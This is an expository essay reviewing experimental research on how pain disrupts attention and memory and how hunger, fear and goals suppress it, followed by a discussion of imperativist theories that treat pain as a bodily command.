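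Forkmann, Dobischat and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of pain on memory*, directly compared pain at two sites. They gave the picture task to 55 people with chronic migraine, 59 with chronic back pain and 59 healthy people, with painful pulses to the forehead or the lower back. They expected head pain to be more disruptive than back pain and patients to be more affected than healthy people, but found neither. The pulses disrupted patients' memory no more than healthy people's, even though patients with chronic pain often complain of poor memory.

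This is encouraging for patients, with two caveats. The healthy group matches one of Kaur's eight samples in size, sex ratio and average age, so it is probably the same group rather than a new replication. Both patient groups had also reported current pain of about 3 out of 10. For many of them, the "no pain" trials were presumably trials with only their usual pain, and the experiment could not measure how much that pain disrupted their performance.

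### Where the loss turns up

Some experiments have found no loss on their main task. In *Impact of Experimentally Induced Pain on Logical Reasoning* (Gubler, Zubler and Troche, 2024), 98 women solved puzzles by finding the missing part of a pattern. For the second half, the experimenters heated the forearms of 51 of them, after applying a chilli extract that makes mild heat painful. These women rated their pain at almost 5 out of 10 on average, but they solved the puzzles as well and as quickly as the others. But a brain rhythm that normally weakens when people engage with a task weakened less in the women in pain. Gubler and colleagues infer that these women had less attention available for the puzzles, but still enough to solve them.

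People may also protect their main task from pain and do worse on another. Keogh, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, had 62 adults cook a simulated breakfast, half of them with painful heat on the ankle. They had to start five foods at different times so they would all be ready together, while also laying a table on another screen. Pain affected the table-laying but not the cooking, which the experimenters had told them to put first, so measuring only the cooking would have missed the effect. In a separate word puzzle, people in pain found as many words as the others.

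Everyday pain may be more disruptive than pain that a volunteer can stop. *A pilot longitudinal study of decrease in cognitive functions* compares the test scores of women with painful periods on their most painful day and on a painless day. On the painful day, they scored 59 instead of 67 on a test of withholding responses and did worse on word fluency, but their working memory and verbal memory did not differ reliably. The drop on the first test is large, but pain may not be the only cause, because the two days also differ in other ways.

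Overall, pain disrupts tasks, but the effect is small, depends on the task, and may not show up in the results the experimenter is measuring.

### Pain or salience

Pain may disrupt tasks only because it stands out by being sudden, intense or new. A sudden loud bang would also make people worse at telling tones apart. The early experiments could not rule out this explanation because they compared electric shocks with pictures of faces, which stand out much less.

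Sinke and colleagues write that recent experiments have shown the interruption is specific to pain and not just a result of how unpleasant the stimulus is. In 2013, for example, a team including Forkmann and Bingel had 24 people look at pictures while receiving either painful heat or equally unpleasant tones. The team reported a change specific to pain in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

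Other results favour salience. When researchers interrupted people's activities with painful or painless stimuli, both made the activity harder to resume, and the painful ones were no worse. Kaur and colleagues, who include three of Sinke's co-authors, are also more cautious than Sinke's paper, warning that by "effect of pain" they do not mean an effect specific to pain. Eccleston and Crombez never claimed that interruption was unique to pain.

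These findings may be compatible, since resuming an activity after a break differs from continuing one through pain. But a tone and heat matched for unpleasantness can still differ in salience. The heat may be more novel or more threatening, and the experiments on threat suggest that this would make it more disruptive. A fairer test would use a painless stimulus that grabs attention as strongly as the pain does. Until there are more such tests, much of the loss could be due to salience, though some may be due to something particular to pain.

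If salience accounts for all of pain's disruption of a task, a noise that stands out enough can be just as disruptive, and the hurt adds nothing. If part of the disruption is particular to pain, that part might come from the hurt, or from the nerve pathways that carry noxious signals, whether or not they produce any feeling.

### Noxious input and felt pain

The experiments cannot separate these last two possibilities because of how researchers choose the stimulus. Sinke and colleagues adjusted the heat for each volunteer to a level they would rate at 70 on a scale from "not painful at all" to "unbearably painful". Forkmann and colleagues did the same with electrical pulses. This calibration makes the pain comparable between people and keeps it tolerable. It also means that noxious input and felt pain occur together on the painful trials, so either could be what lowers the volunteer's score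 by two percentage points.

Varying the threat doesn't separate the feeling of pain from the disruption either. A weak shock reduced performance more in the volunteers who had heard the warning, but the warning may also have made the shock hurt more. If so, the feeling and the disruption increased together, and either could have caused the other. The timing is also inconclusive. People did worst on tones that came a tenth of a second after a shock began, but they responded to those tones later still, and by then the shock may well have hurt.

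Gubler and colleagues' puzzle study comes closest to separating felt pain from disruption. The women felt pain but their performance did not measurably drop, so feeling pain is not enough to disrupt every task. It would be more useful to know whether feeling pain is necessary for disruption. To find out, an experimenter would have to test whether a noxious stimulus disrupts a task in people who are awake but do not feel it.

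## When hunger, danger and goals override pain

Some badly wounded soldiers are fully alert but say they feel no pain. Such cases cast doubt on the idea that pain is an interrupt nothing can override. Someone can override pain by acting despite it, by keeping it out of attention or by switching off its source, and the evidence differs for each.

### The price of a shell

People will accept pain for money. Wiech and Tracey describe experiments in which volunteers chose between sums of money that came with a low or high chance of a mild or strong electric shock. The usual model of such choices calculates an action's value by subtracting its drawbacks, including pain, from the value of its outcome. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, responded to the payment people expected, but less so when they also expected a stronger shock. In a similar experiment, brain activity suggested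 that pain and money interact in a more complicated way than subtraction.

These volunteers were weighing pain they had not yet felt, which cannot interrupt them as a burn does. Hermit crabs make a similar choice while being shocked. A hermit crab protects its soft abdomen by living in an empty snail shell, and the common European species prefers periwinkle shells to top shells. In 2009, Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood wired up shells of both kinds and gave the crabs inside shocks of increasing strength. Crabs in periwinkle shells put up with stronger shocks before leaving than crabs in top shells did.

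Barry Magee and Elwood later found that crabs were also less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator. A smell can't weaken a shock, whereas the earlier difference between the two kinds of shell might have arisen because one conducted the shock differently or was easier to hold on to. In another of Elwood and Appel's experiments, most of the crabs stayed in their shells throughout. When then offered a new shell, the shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones and inspected it less before moving in.

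If leaving were a simple reflex, a crab would leave its shell at the same strength of shock every time. Instead, the shock's priority must depend on what the crab would lose by leaving, and the shock goes on affecting the crab's choices after it has stopped. Elwood rightly argues that we should expect this if crabs feel pain, but we should expect the same of a crab that weighed shocks against shells without feeling anything. People also weigh costs they don't feel, such as next month's rent. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how crabs prioritize shocks, but only weak evidence that they feel them.

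### Holding a colour in mind

People who act despite pain may still be interrupted by it. Legrain, Crombez and Mouraux (2011), in *Controlling Attention to Nociceptive Stimuli with Working Memory*, tested whether people can prevent this interruption. Their 14 volunteers pressed a key to report the colour of two discs on a screen. Just before the discs appeared, the volunteers usually received a harmless electrical pulse near the wrist. On about one trial in six, they instead received a laser pulse on the back of the hand, which felt like a slightly painful pinprick. The laser slowed their responses when they reported the colour immediately, but not when they had to remember each colour and report it one trial later.

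The protection didn't depend on how hard the task was, which fits the distraction experiments, where difficulty also explained the results poorly. People responded faster in the memory version, since they could prepare each answer in advance, so it wasn't simply a harder task that used up the attention the laser would have captured. In a second task, people judged whether two colours matched, and having to remember the previous colour slowed them down but still protected them from the laser. Legrain and colleagues think the protection came from actively rehearsing the colour, which kept people's attention guided by the task's goal.

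The pain was mild and each pulse lasted a twentieth of a second, so the result doesn't show that memorising colours would help with severe, prolonged pain such as that of a kidney stone. The experimenters chose not to ask for pain ratings during the task, because that would have made the laser relevant to it. Response times alone cannot show whether the volunteers felt each pinprick as sharply as ever while responding at normal speed, or barely noticed it.

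In *Modulation of attention to pain by goal-directed action*, Pinto, Van Damme and colleagues (2023) found that a goal involving movement did not protect attention from the threat of pain, although they had expected that it would also do so. Forty-five volunteers steered a robotic arm along three paths. One path sometimes brought a shock, which the volunteers had rated at nearly 8 out of 10. Another carried the same risk of a shock, but accurate steering also earned tickets in a lottery for a prize worth €100. The third brought neither shocks nor tickets. To measure attention, the researchers recorded the brain's response to harmless vibrations on the volunteers' moving arm. One part of this response was larger on both paths that threatened pain, and the lottery tickets did not reduce it.

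The lottery may not have been tempting enough. The task also required people to pay attention to the arm that might hurt, so the goal and the threat both drew attention to the same place. And because Pinto and colleagues measured responses to touch, their result is more about watching for pain than being interrupted by it. Still, their preregistered prediction failed, which counts against the simple view that any valued goal stops pain from capturing attention.

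Protection of this kind may also stop working when pain is strong enough. In two experiments, students did computer tasks with one hand in very cold water. In the first, the tasks lowered their pain ratings slightly, from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 10, and the pain did not affect their performance. In the second, which used a different cold-water procedure, the pain made the students less accurate and the task no longer relieved it. The researchers suggested that the task takes priority below some level of pain and the pain takes priority above it. This seems plausible, but the relief in the first experiment was statistically borderline, and comparing two experiments cannot show whether there is a sharp threshold or a gradual change.

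### Wounded men in Italy

Nobody can ethically recreate in a laboratory the conditions in which people seem to override pain most completely. The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well* recounts that Henry Beecher, an American military doctor, questioned 215 seriously wounded men in Italy in 1943 and 1944 as they waited on the shore for boats to hospital. *Pain in men wounded in battle* (Beecher, 1946) included men with five kinds of severe wound, such as a broken long bone with an open wound or a penetrating wound of the abdomen, and excluded anyone who was confused or in shock. According to the history blog Points, 32% of the men he asked within 12 hours of their injury reported no pain, and another 25% only slight pain.

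Surgeons had long known of such cases. *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of medical beliefs about who feels pain and how much, quotes a surgical textbook of 1853 on injuries that "often pass unnoticed" in the heat of action. But Beecher's men were no longer in action when he spoke to them. He thought their pain depended on what the wound meant to them, which for a soldier was a way out of the fighting. He later compared the soldiers with civilians recovering from surgery, who generally had less tissue damage but were much more likely to want a painkiller.

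The figures depend on what soldiers were willing to tell an officer, and some of the men may still have had morphine in their blood. But *Pain Sensitivity* also reports Beecher's observation that men who said their wounds did not hurt would still protest when someone clumsily put a needle in a vein. This makes stoicism a less likely explanation, since a man hiding the pain of a shattered leg could presumably also keep quiet about a needle. It also suggests that something had suppressed the pain of the wound while leaving the men able to feel pain from a new injury.

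### Fear and recuperation

Danger can make rats slower to respond to painful heat. In the tail-flick test, an experimenter directs a hot beam of light at a rat's tail and times how long the rat takes to move it. In 1980, Lewis, Cannon and Liebeskind gave rats foot shocks that they could not escape, and found that the rats were slower to flick their tails afterwards. Researchers call this effect stress-induced analgesia. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, prevented the effect when the shocks were intermittent and lasted half an hour, but not when they were continuous and lasted three minutes, so rats must have at least two ways of suppressing the response. Lester and Fanselow reported in 1985 that exposure to a cat also produced analgesia, so the stress does not have to be painful.

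Tail-flicking is a spinal reflex, like pulling a hand off a hot pan, so a slower flick shows that the suppression reaches the spinal cord, but not that the rat feels less pain.

In 1980, Robert Bolles and Michael Fanselow proposed that these effects occur because fear and pain are competing motivational systems with different functions. Fear makes an animal defend itself by freezing, fleeing or fighting, while pain makes it rest and look after its injuries. A rat that stops to lick a wounded paw in front of a cat is likely to be killed, so fear should inhibit pain for as long as the danger lasts. Once the danger has passed, pain should take over and make the animal rest while it heals.

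In 1982, Fanselow and Baackes injected rats in the paw with dilute formalin, an irritant that makes them lick the paw. In a box where they had received shocks, the rats froze and licked less. An opioid-blocking drug restored some of the licking. Freezing and licking are hard to do at once, so less licking alone would not show that the paw hurt less. But the drug's effect suggests that fear also reduced the pain signal, or at least the response to it.

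In Bolles and Fanselow's theory, fear mainly drives escape, whereas in Eccleston and Crombez's model pain does. Bolles and Fanselow can more easily explain why people guard a burnt hand long after letting go of the pan, but their theory doesn't fit Beecher's soldiers very well. Men waiting for a hospital boat have left most of the danger behind, so by then pain should be making them rest.

The idea that fear suppresses pain also seems to conflict with the experiments in which a warning of severe pain made weak shocks more disruptive. A possible explanation comes from Rhudy and Meagher (2000), who found that people who had just received a few shocks became less sensitive to heat, while people who were only waiting for shocks became more sensitive. They called the first state fear and the second anxiety. Pain's priority may therefore rise while a threat is still expected and fall once it has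 arrived.

### A decision in the brainstem

In the 2000s, the neurologist Howard Fields extended the idea beyond fear. According to his motivation-decision model, an animal often has to choose between responding to a noxious stimulus and doing something else, such as fleeing or eating. Its brain usually makes this choice without deliberation. If the other need matters more, the brain suppresses the noxious signal; otherwise, it can amplify the signal.

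To suppress pain, areas of the forebrain that deal with threats and bodily needs send signals to the periaqueductal grey, a region in the midbrain. The signals then pass to the rostral ventromedial medulla, lower in the brainstem, and on to the part of the spinal cord where nerve fibres from the skin make their first connections. This part of the medulla contains what Fields and his colleagues named "off-cells", which hold back noxious signals in the spinal cord, and "on-cells", which boost them. Just before a rat pulls away from heat, its off-cells stop firing and its on-cells start. Morphine keeps the off-cells firing, so the rat doesn't pull away.

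In mice, a signal that predicts a shock reduces pain behaviour, and researchers have traced this effect to cells that link the same two regions. The evidence in people is less direct. *A review of descending pain modulation in humans* describes brain-imaging studies in which activity in several of these regions was more strongly correlated in people who rated their pain as more intense. This fits a pathway that can amplify pain as well as suppress it, but a correlation doesn't show which region influences which.

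The "decision" Fields describes may be a competition between signals, and its result may determine how much of the noxious signal gets through to be felt. The word can mislead because the rat doesn't have to compare how bad its foot feels with how much it fears the cat.

### Hungry mice

The best evidence for such a competition comes from J. Nicholas Betley's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain by a Competing Need*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) kept mice without food for 24 hours and then gave them several pain tests. One was the formalin test, in which a chemical injected into the paw makes mice lick it, at first because of the chemical itself and again later because of inflammation.

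| Test | Kind of pain | Hungry mice compared with fed mice |
|---|---|---|
| Hot plate | Acute heat | No clear difference |
| Fine filament pressed on the skin | Acute pressure | No clear difference |
| Formalin, early phase | Acute chemical irritation | No clear difference |
| Formalin, later phase | Inflammation | Licked less |
| Return to a place where they had been in pain | Inflammation | Did not avoid the place, while fed mice did |

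The last test is the most informative about how the pain felt. A mouse might lick its paw less because it is busy looking for food, but if it also fails to avoid the place later, the experience there was probably less unpleasant. (Hunger may also have affected how well the mice learned about the place, so this is not conclusive.)

Alhadeff and colleagues then looked for the circuit. Hunger activates AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that send branches to many parts of the brain. The experimenters switched on the cells serving one destination at a time. Only those that reach the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, greatly reduced the inflammatory pain, about as much as hunger or a painkiller did. There are roughly 300 of these cells, according to Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain*. They release neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule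 that acts on Y1 receptors in the parabrachial nucleus. When the experimenters blocked receptors for neuropeptide Y, the hungry mice responded to the inflammation again.

The parabrachial nucleus is a sensible place for this to happen. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review of the neurobiology, describes it as the main gateway through which danger signals reach higher parts of the brain. It also reports that inactivating some of the nucleus's cells relieves the extra sensitivity that follows an injury without changing ordinary responses to noxious stimuli. Hunger is similarly selective, which is useful because a starving mouse can neglect a sore paw while it looks for food but still has to pull its foot off a hot surface.

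Acute pain can also suppress hunger. Heat pain, for example, inhibits the hunger neurons. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated a group of pain-responsive cells that run from the parabrachial nucleus to the hypothalamus, and the mice ate less often and became less willing to work for food. Since hunger can suppress pain that has lasted for some time, neither one always overrides the other.

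Betley and his collaborators followed this up in 2025 with a study of the parabrachial cells that carry Y1 receptors. Penn Today reports that the cells kept firing steadily during enduring pain, rather than only in short bursts when something hurt the animals. Thirst and fear also reduced enduring pain, again through neuropeptide Y. The researchers had expected the cells to form a distinct cluster, but found them scattered among many other types. They don't know why, but suspect the scattering lets the brain damp several kinds of painful input at once.

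The results support Fields's general idea, but not the assumption that a more urgent need suppresses every kind of pain. They also resemble Beecher's observation about the needle, since his soldiers and the hungry mice both seem to have responded normally to a new injury while an older one bothered them less. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the soldiers were presumably not all hungry and nobody has shown that the same circuit works this way in people.

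Betley has said that the competition between drives happens "before something like pain is even perceived". If he is right, a mouse doesn't need to feel pain for the noxious signal to compete with hunger, and it feels pain only after the signal has overridden hunger. The finding that hunger acts on a relay in the brainstem makes his view plausible. But the experimenters measured behaviour and neural activity, neither of which can establish when a mouse begins to feel something.

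### Who controls the mask

Hungry mice behaved much like mice given an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but for a different reason. The drug reduces the inflammation in the paw that causes the pain, whereas hunger acts in the brainstem on signals from a paw that is still inflamed. The pain came back when the experimenters blocked the receptors, even though the mice had still not eaten. The paw must therefore have been sending noxious signals all along, while hunger masked the interrupt.

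This makes pain maskable, but people usually can't mask it at will. They can choose to concentrate on a task, which may keep a pinprick from distracting them. They can't decide to be terrified, and fasting for a day would be an impractical way to treat a sore hand even if it worked in people. If people could turn pain off whenever it was inconvenient, it probably wouldn't protect them for long, as the surgeon Paul Brand found when patients switched off the artificial warning devices he had made for them.

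Pain therefore has a high priority, but how high depends on the kind of pain, the creature's other needs and what the creature is trying to do. People can often act despite pain, even though they can rarely stop it at will.

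## Pain as a command to protect the body

A hiker sprains her ankle, stops mid-sentence, sits down, and then limps for three weeks. The idea that pain is a high-priority interrupt explains why she stopped talking, but not why she keeps protecting the ankle. Imperativists explain the limp by saying that pain is a command, something like "Don't put weight on this ankle!"

### What a description leaves out

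Imperativism began as a way to fix intentionalism, the view that how an experience feels depends on its content. In *A Summary of the Imperative Content Strategy*, Martínez gives an example: seeing something red feels as it does because the experience has content like "There is a red patch there". The philosopher Michael Tye extended this idea to pain. On his account, the hiker's pain represents damage or disorder in her ankle.

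One difficulty is that nobody seems to hallucinate pain. A man who learns that the red patch he saw was a hallucination takes back the claim that he saw one, but the hiker doesn't take back the claim that her ankle hurts when a scan shows nothing wrong with it. Tye answers that people use the word "pain" for both the experience and the condition it represents, but care mainly about the experience. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, asks why they would care more about the experience with pain when they don't with sight. He thinks the explanation is that a pain includes a command. A command can't be false, so nobody can hallucinate that part of the pain.

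In *Imperativism*, a series of blog posts about his book *What the Body Commands*, Klein (2015) applies the same idea to pain in a missing limb. Such a pain is neither true nor false, but it is misleading, like "Close the door!" in a room without a door, because both presuppose something false.

Pain also gives people little information about what is wrong. Klein describes his lower back hurting while he lifts weights. He can't tell whether he has injured it, is about to injure it or is merely tired, but he is sure he should stop. Similarly, the hiker may not be able to tell whether she has a sprain or a small fracture, since the two can hurt in much the same way, but she should stay off the ankle in either case.

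A final difficulty is that descriptions don't obviously motivate anyone to act. David Armstrong, who earlier defended the view that pain is a kind of perception, added a desire. The hiker perceives a disturbance in her ankle, and the perception makes her want it to stop. Martínez replies that such a desire isn't enough to make an experience unpleasant. If a quirk of wiring made a man want to stop seeing his injured foot as soon as he saw it, the sight still wouldn't hurt. Imperativists instead make the motivation part of the pain's content.

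### Four commands for one ankle

Richard Hall, Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein proposed imperative accounts within a few years of each other, but they disagree about what a pain commands.

Klein (2007), in *An imperative theory of pain*, proposed that pain is a command not to do something. Other bodily sensations each call for one kind of action, as hunger calls for eating. Klein could find no action that all pains call for, but he thought they all forbid something, as a pain in the ankle forbids moving in a way that would put weight on it. He also held that this prohibition is the pain's whole content, so the pain does not also describe damage. This makes him a "pure" imperativist, and by his own account he is still the only one.

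In *If It Itches, Scratch!* (2008), Hall argued that the content of an itch is the command "Scratch here!" On his account, pain also describes the body. The hiker's pain describes the condition of her ankle and commands her to stop what she is doing with it.

Martínez thinks both accounts stay too close to everyday orders such as "Open the door!", which call for one action. He compares pain to wanting his wife's basketball team to win, which might lead him to buy new balls or cheer loudly but doesn't require either. In *Pain as Reasons*, he gives the command as "See to it that bodily damage d does not exist", where d is the specific damage. The hiker can obey this by resting the ankle, putting ice on it or going to a doctor.

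A doctor examining the ankle may have to press on it. He argues against Klein that the hiker's pain gives her a reason to allow this, which a ban on putting weight on the ankle could never do. But someone who lets a doctor press on a sprain usually still feels an urge to pull away. Klein can say that the ban still applies and that the hiker acts against it because she wants to recover. They disagree about whether going to the doctor is part of what the pain commands or something the hiker works out for herself.

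In his 2015 book, Klein replaced the ban with a command to protect:

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

B is a body part, E is the kind of thing to keep it from, and P is a ranking that reflects the pain's intensity. For the hiker, B is the ankle and E is bearing weight.

| Theory | What the ankle pain commands | Does it also describe the ankle? | Ways to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein's ban (2007) | Don't put weight on this ankle! | No | Sit, hop or use crutches |
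| Hall's mixed account (2008) | Stop what you are doing with this ankle! | Yes | Stop walking |
| Martínez's schema | See to it that this damage does not exist! | Yes, in the 2010 version | Rest it, ice it or see a doctor |
| Klein's protective command (2015) | Keep this ankle from bearing weight, with this priority! | No | Sit, hop or use crutches |

Klein's two commands hardly differ for a sprained ankle. They differ more for body parts that people can't move at will, because a person can't refrain from using a kidney but might still be able to protect one.

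The 2015 version is also more ambitious, because Klein wants B, E and P to account for where a pain is, what it is like and how intense it is. He thinks the sharp pain from a hot stove and the dull ache of the healing burn differ in what a person has to do to protect the skin. Fulkerson, in his review of *What the Body Commands*, doubts that there are enough different protective actions to match the variety of pains. Bees have stung him twice on the same big toe, each time with a different mixture of itching, burning and shooting pain, and he can't imagine what different actions the two pains could have commanded. Bain (2017), in his review of the same book, adds that very specific commands would leave people no room to decide how to obey, although Klein thinks they have some. Klein's command explains the limp well, but it explains much less convincingly why one pain throbs and another stings.

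### Hunger, thirst and a sprain

Klein came to imperativism by asking what pain is for. He starts with sensations such as hunger, thirst, itch and the need to breathe, which help keep some condition of the body within a safe range. The body makes many adjustments automatically, such as sweating. Others require the whole creature to act, and a sensation pushes it to do so. Thirst, for example, pushes it to drink, which ends both the shortage of water and the thirst.

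Klein calls these homeostatic sensations and argues that they are commands. They motivate one kind of action while providing little information. For instance, he had assumed that the feeling of suffocation came from a lack of oxygen, and was astonished to learn that it comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide. A suffocating person doesn't need to know this to take a breath.

These sensations also leave more room for choice than reflexes do. Suppose a creature is more hungry than thirsty, but there is a lion by the berries. It can go to the river first and eat later, though its hunger keeps pushing it towards food in the meantime. As Bain summarises the idea, the creature has some choice about when and how to meet the demand, but not about whether to meet it.

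Klein thinks pain fits the same pattern. A creature has pain when something threatens part of its body, the pain makes it protect that part, and the threat then passes. Following the neuroscientist Patrick Wall, he emphasizes recovery. People who can't feel pain usually die from many small injuries that never heal, rather than from a few dramatic ones. Casser, in *The Function of Pain*, describes a woman known as Miss C., who felt nothing when she stood badly or slept in an awkward position. She seems to have lacked whatever makes the hiker limp. Her knees, hip and spine gradually broke down, and she died at 29.

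Klein concludes that pain can't be a mere report of damage. "Mere signals can always be ignored," he writes. When two people are carrying a sofa, he points out, "Drop your end!" works better than a remark about the sofa. But people can ignore commands too, so his point must be that a command gives someone a reason to act even if they know nothing else, whereas a report leads them to act only if they care about what it reports. This doesn't settle whether a signal that is hard to ignore also has to be felt.

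The argument from homeostasis has some gaps. Miss C.'s case shows that pain is useful, but not that it is a command, since someone who never learned that her joints were under strain would also have failed to rest them. Bain raises the case of a person who jumps out of a scalding shower, which looks more like defence than recovery. Fulkerson points out that bright lights, disgusting smells and bitter tastes also push people towards fairly uniform protective actions. If that makes a sensation a command, then a bad smell is a command too, and the claim about pain is no longer very interesting. Martínez and Klein, in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use a mathematical model of signalling to give the claim stronger support.

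### Gates and filters

Casser cites the brain's power to suppress pain in support of Klein's negative claim that pain's function is not to inform. Other senses also suppress information, but they work like a filter. If someone stares at a cross in the middle of a drawing, the rest of the drawing may fade because it hasn't changed and the visual system has already registered it. The suppression of pain can work more like a gate, blocking information that is both new and important, as when a soldier fights on without knowing that he is wounded. Casser remarks that if vision worked this way, people would sometimes simply not see.

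A command theory can explain the gate more easily. Klein suggests, much as Bolles and Fanselow did, that pain mostly keeps people from acting, so it makes sense for the body to suppress pain until they are safe.

But Casser cautions that imperativists have to defend their own claim about function. He argues that a plausible story about why natural selection favoured a trait is easy to invent and isn't evidence. Nobody knows which creatures first felt pain or what advantage it gave them. Casser directs this objection at those who think pain evolved to inform, but it applies equally to Klein's claim that pain evolved to make creatures protect themselves. Klein can point to what pain does now, which is better evidence than a story about the distant past. But this evidence doesn't show that every pain serves to make creatures protect themselves, and Klein needs a function common to all pains.

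### Why anyone obeys an ankle

A stranger can shout "Sit down!" at the hiker without giving her any reason to sit. A command motivates people only if they accept the authority of its source. Klein therefore needs to explain what gives the body its authority.

Klein borrows an account of authority from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. When someone accepts an authority, its command gives them a reason to act and a further reason to keep taking that first reason into account, so that they don't weigh the matter afresh each time. On this view, the hiker accepts her body as an authority because she cares about it. This care comes before any reflection, so she doesn't first ask whether her ankle deserves protection. Klein also uses the loss of such care to explain pain asymbolia.

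Assaf, a reader of Klein's *Imperativism* posts, objected that pain doesn't seem to work like an order. A soldier can conclude that an order is illegal, or that the officer isn't thinking clearly, and then the order no longer moves her. But a man running from a wolf on a bad ankle will limp even if he is certain that he ought to ignore the ankle. In Assaf's comparison, pain seems more like pushing a soldier out of a plane, which works whatever she thinks, than ordering her to jump, which works only if she accepts the order.

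Klein replied that someone who starts to deliberate about a command has already stopped treating it as authoritative. On his view, the soldier who deliberates must be asking whether to accept the officer's authority, rather than whether to obey this particular order. He thinks people could reject their body's authority only by no longer caring about their body, and that there are good biological reasons why they can't reason themselves into that. He allows that some experienced meditators and people with chronic pain may manage something like it. He also concedes that real authorities have limits, so a soldier may at least have to ask whether an order falls within them.

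This explains why the authority is so hard to reject, but "acceptance" is a strange word for something that no amount of reasoning can withdraw. Such acceptance is hard to distinguish from a nervous system that simply makes people protect themselves. Bain raises a similar worry. If accepting the body's authority only means being disposed to obey it, the idea explains very little. If it means treating the commands as reasons, it may be too sophisticated for babies and animals, even though pain motivates them too.

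Fulkerson prefers to explain pain without appealing to authority. He notes that telling a toddler what to do has its limits, so parents also use rewards and punishments or pick the child up. He thinks pain probably works in these more direct ways, by capturing attention, biasing movement and rewarding compliance. He points to the pain of eating hot peppers, which people know is a false alarm. If it were like a spoken order, they could reject it and it would stop. Klein would answer that knowing an order is silly doesn't remove the authority behind it. But Fulkerson's account has the advantage of explaining pain in the same way for babies and adults.

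### Ranking the commands

Critics have argued that commands can't explain why some pains are more intense than others. A description can represent more or less damage, but it is less obvious how one command could be more intense than another with the same content. The philosophers Brian Cutter and Michael Tye compared a polite "please stop" with "stop" followed by three exclamation marks. The two seem to have the same content and differ only in urgency. If pains also differ only in urgency, then how a pain feels doesn't depend on its content alone, and intentionalism, the view that it does, is false.

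Klein and Martínez, in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, reply that Cutter and Tye's examples differ in politeness, which is not the same as intensity. They then build intensity into the content. They start by identifying the content of a command with a set of possible worlds, or ways that things might be, in which the person obeys it. This isn't quite enough. "Raise money for Oxfam!" could mean that any amount will do, or that the more the better. The same worlds count as obedience on either reading, so the difference must lie in how the command ranks those worlds. Klein and Martínez therefore treat the content as a pair:

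content of a command = ⟨W, ≽⟩

W is the set of worlds in which the person obeys the command, and ≽ ranks all possible worlds from better to worse. The ranking therefore includes worlds in which the person obeys a different command instead, and it can place those worlds above the ones in W.

They model this on Autovon, an American telephone network built to keep working during a nuclear attack. Its keypads had four extra keys for setting a call's importance. When the lines were full, a more important call would disconnect a less important one, so an "immediate" call took precedence over a "routine" call but gave way to a "flash" call.

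Suppose the hiker is thirsty and the nearest stream is a short walk away. Her pain commands her to rest her ankle, and her thirst commands her to drink. She obeys one command at the expense of the other if she obeys only that one, or obeys it sooner. In the simplest case, the pain is more intense than the thirst if both commands rank every world in which she rests the ankle at the expense of drinking above every world in which she drinks at the expense of resting it.

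This doesn't help to compare a severe pain with a mild one in the same ankle, because she would obey both by doing the same thing. Klein and Martínez compare such commands by ranking each against a third. Suppose she also wants to reach a mountain hut before dark. The severe pain ranks resting the ankle above reaching the hut, but the mild pain doesn't, so the severe pain is more intense. More exactly, one command is more intense than another if at least one comparison of these kinds favours it and none favours the other.

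The model can also explain how one pain can be twice as intense as another. If resting the ankle ranks equally with €10 when the pain is mild and with €20 when it is severe, the severe pain is twice as intense, provided that other comparisons give the same ratio. This doesn't require the pain to measure anything in the ankle. But some pairs of commands may have no order. If the pain and the thirst each rank their own command above the other's, neither is more intense, and something else has to determine what the hiker does.

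Klein and Martínez distinguish a pain's intensity from its priority in action. A sore toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears, even if the pain is as intense as before. The "priority P" in Klein's schema is therefore actually the pain's intensity. Which demand a person acts on also depends on their other goals and on what else is happening.

### From a ranking to an interrupt

With a few additions, such a ranking can produce an interrupt. Suppose the hiker twists her ankle while walking to the hut. Some process in her compares the new command with her current goal and, because protecting the ankle ranks higher, suspends the walking and gives control to whatever will take the weight off her foot. In Norman and Shallice's theory, for example, a higher rank could give the routine for sitting down a higher activation value, so that it displaces the routine for walking.

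The ranking alone would not interrupt the hiker. On Autovon, switching equipment had to cut off the routine calls. Klein and Martínez don't commit to a mechanism, but they suggest that a command might add an item to something like a to-do list. An item on a to-do list has no effect until someone looks at the list, so the command would interrupt the hiker only if something made her check the list at once.

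A command also differs from an interrupt in that it consists of instructions, which an interrupt can do without. An interrupt is complete once control has passed, and the shocks in the tone experiments disrupted people mainly at the start. But the hiker's command stays in force for weeks, including the hours when it rarely breaks her concentration. A command also needs someone to accept it, unlike an interrupt, which needs only the right connections.

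A signal's power to get through can also differ from the importance of what it commands, another difference that Klein and Martínez mention in passing. Autovon ranked calls regardless of what the callers wanted. If the White House had called to order a pizza during a nuclear war, its call would have displaced every other, but nobody would have hurried to make the pizza. Pain may sometimes be like this. Van Damme and colleagues' office worker, who has had surgery and fears for his back, may stop working because of a small twinge that only calls for a change of position.

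Fulkerson and Klein could both be partly right. Pain might capture attention by a direct causal route, as Fulkerson thinks, and then convey a command about what to protect, as Klein thinks. On this view, a person in pain breaks off mid-sentence because of the interrupt and limps because of the command.

### Throbbing ankles and kidney stones

In 2009, the philosopher Maura Tumulty raised two objections to Klein's view that pain is a command not to use the injured part of the body. Klein answered them in *Response to Tumulty on Pain and Imperatives* (2010). The first objection is that scratching an itch usually makes it go away, but resting a sprained ankle doesn't stop it throbbing. If the pain is a command and the hiker is obeying it, Klein has to explain why the pain continues.

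Klein later answered that the command is a standing one. Fulkerson explains this with the example of a general who orders an officer to protect a bridge. The order remains in force until further notice, whether or not anyone is attacking, so the officer hasn't finished obeying after guarding the bridge for an hour. Similarly, the hiker has to protect her ankle for as long as it is healing. This is a good answer, though it makes pain rather less like hunger, which goes away soon after a meal.

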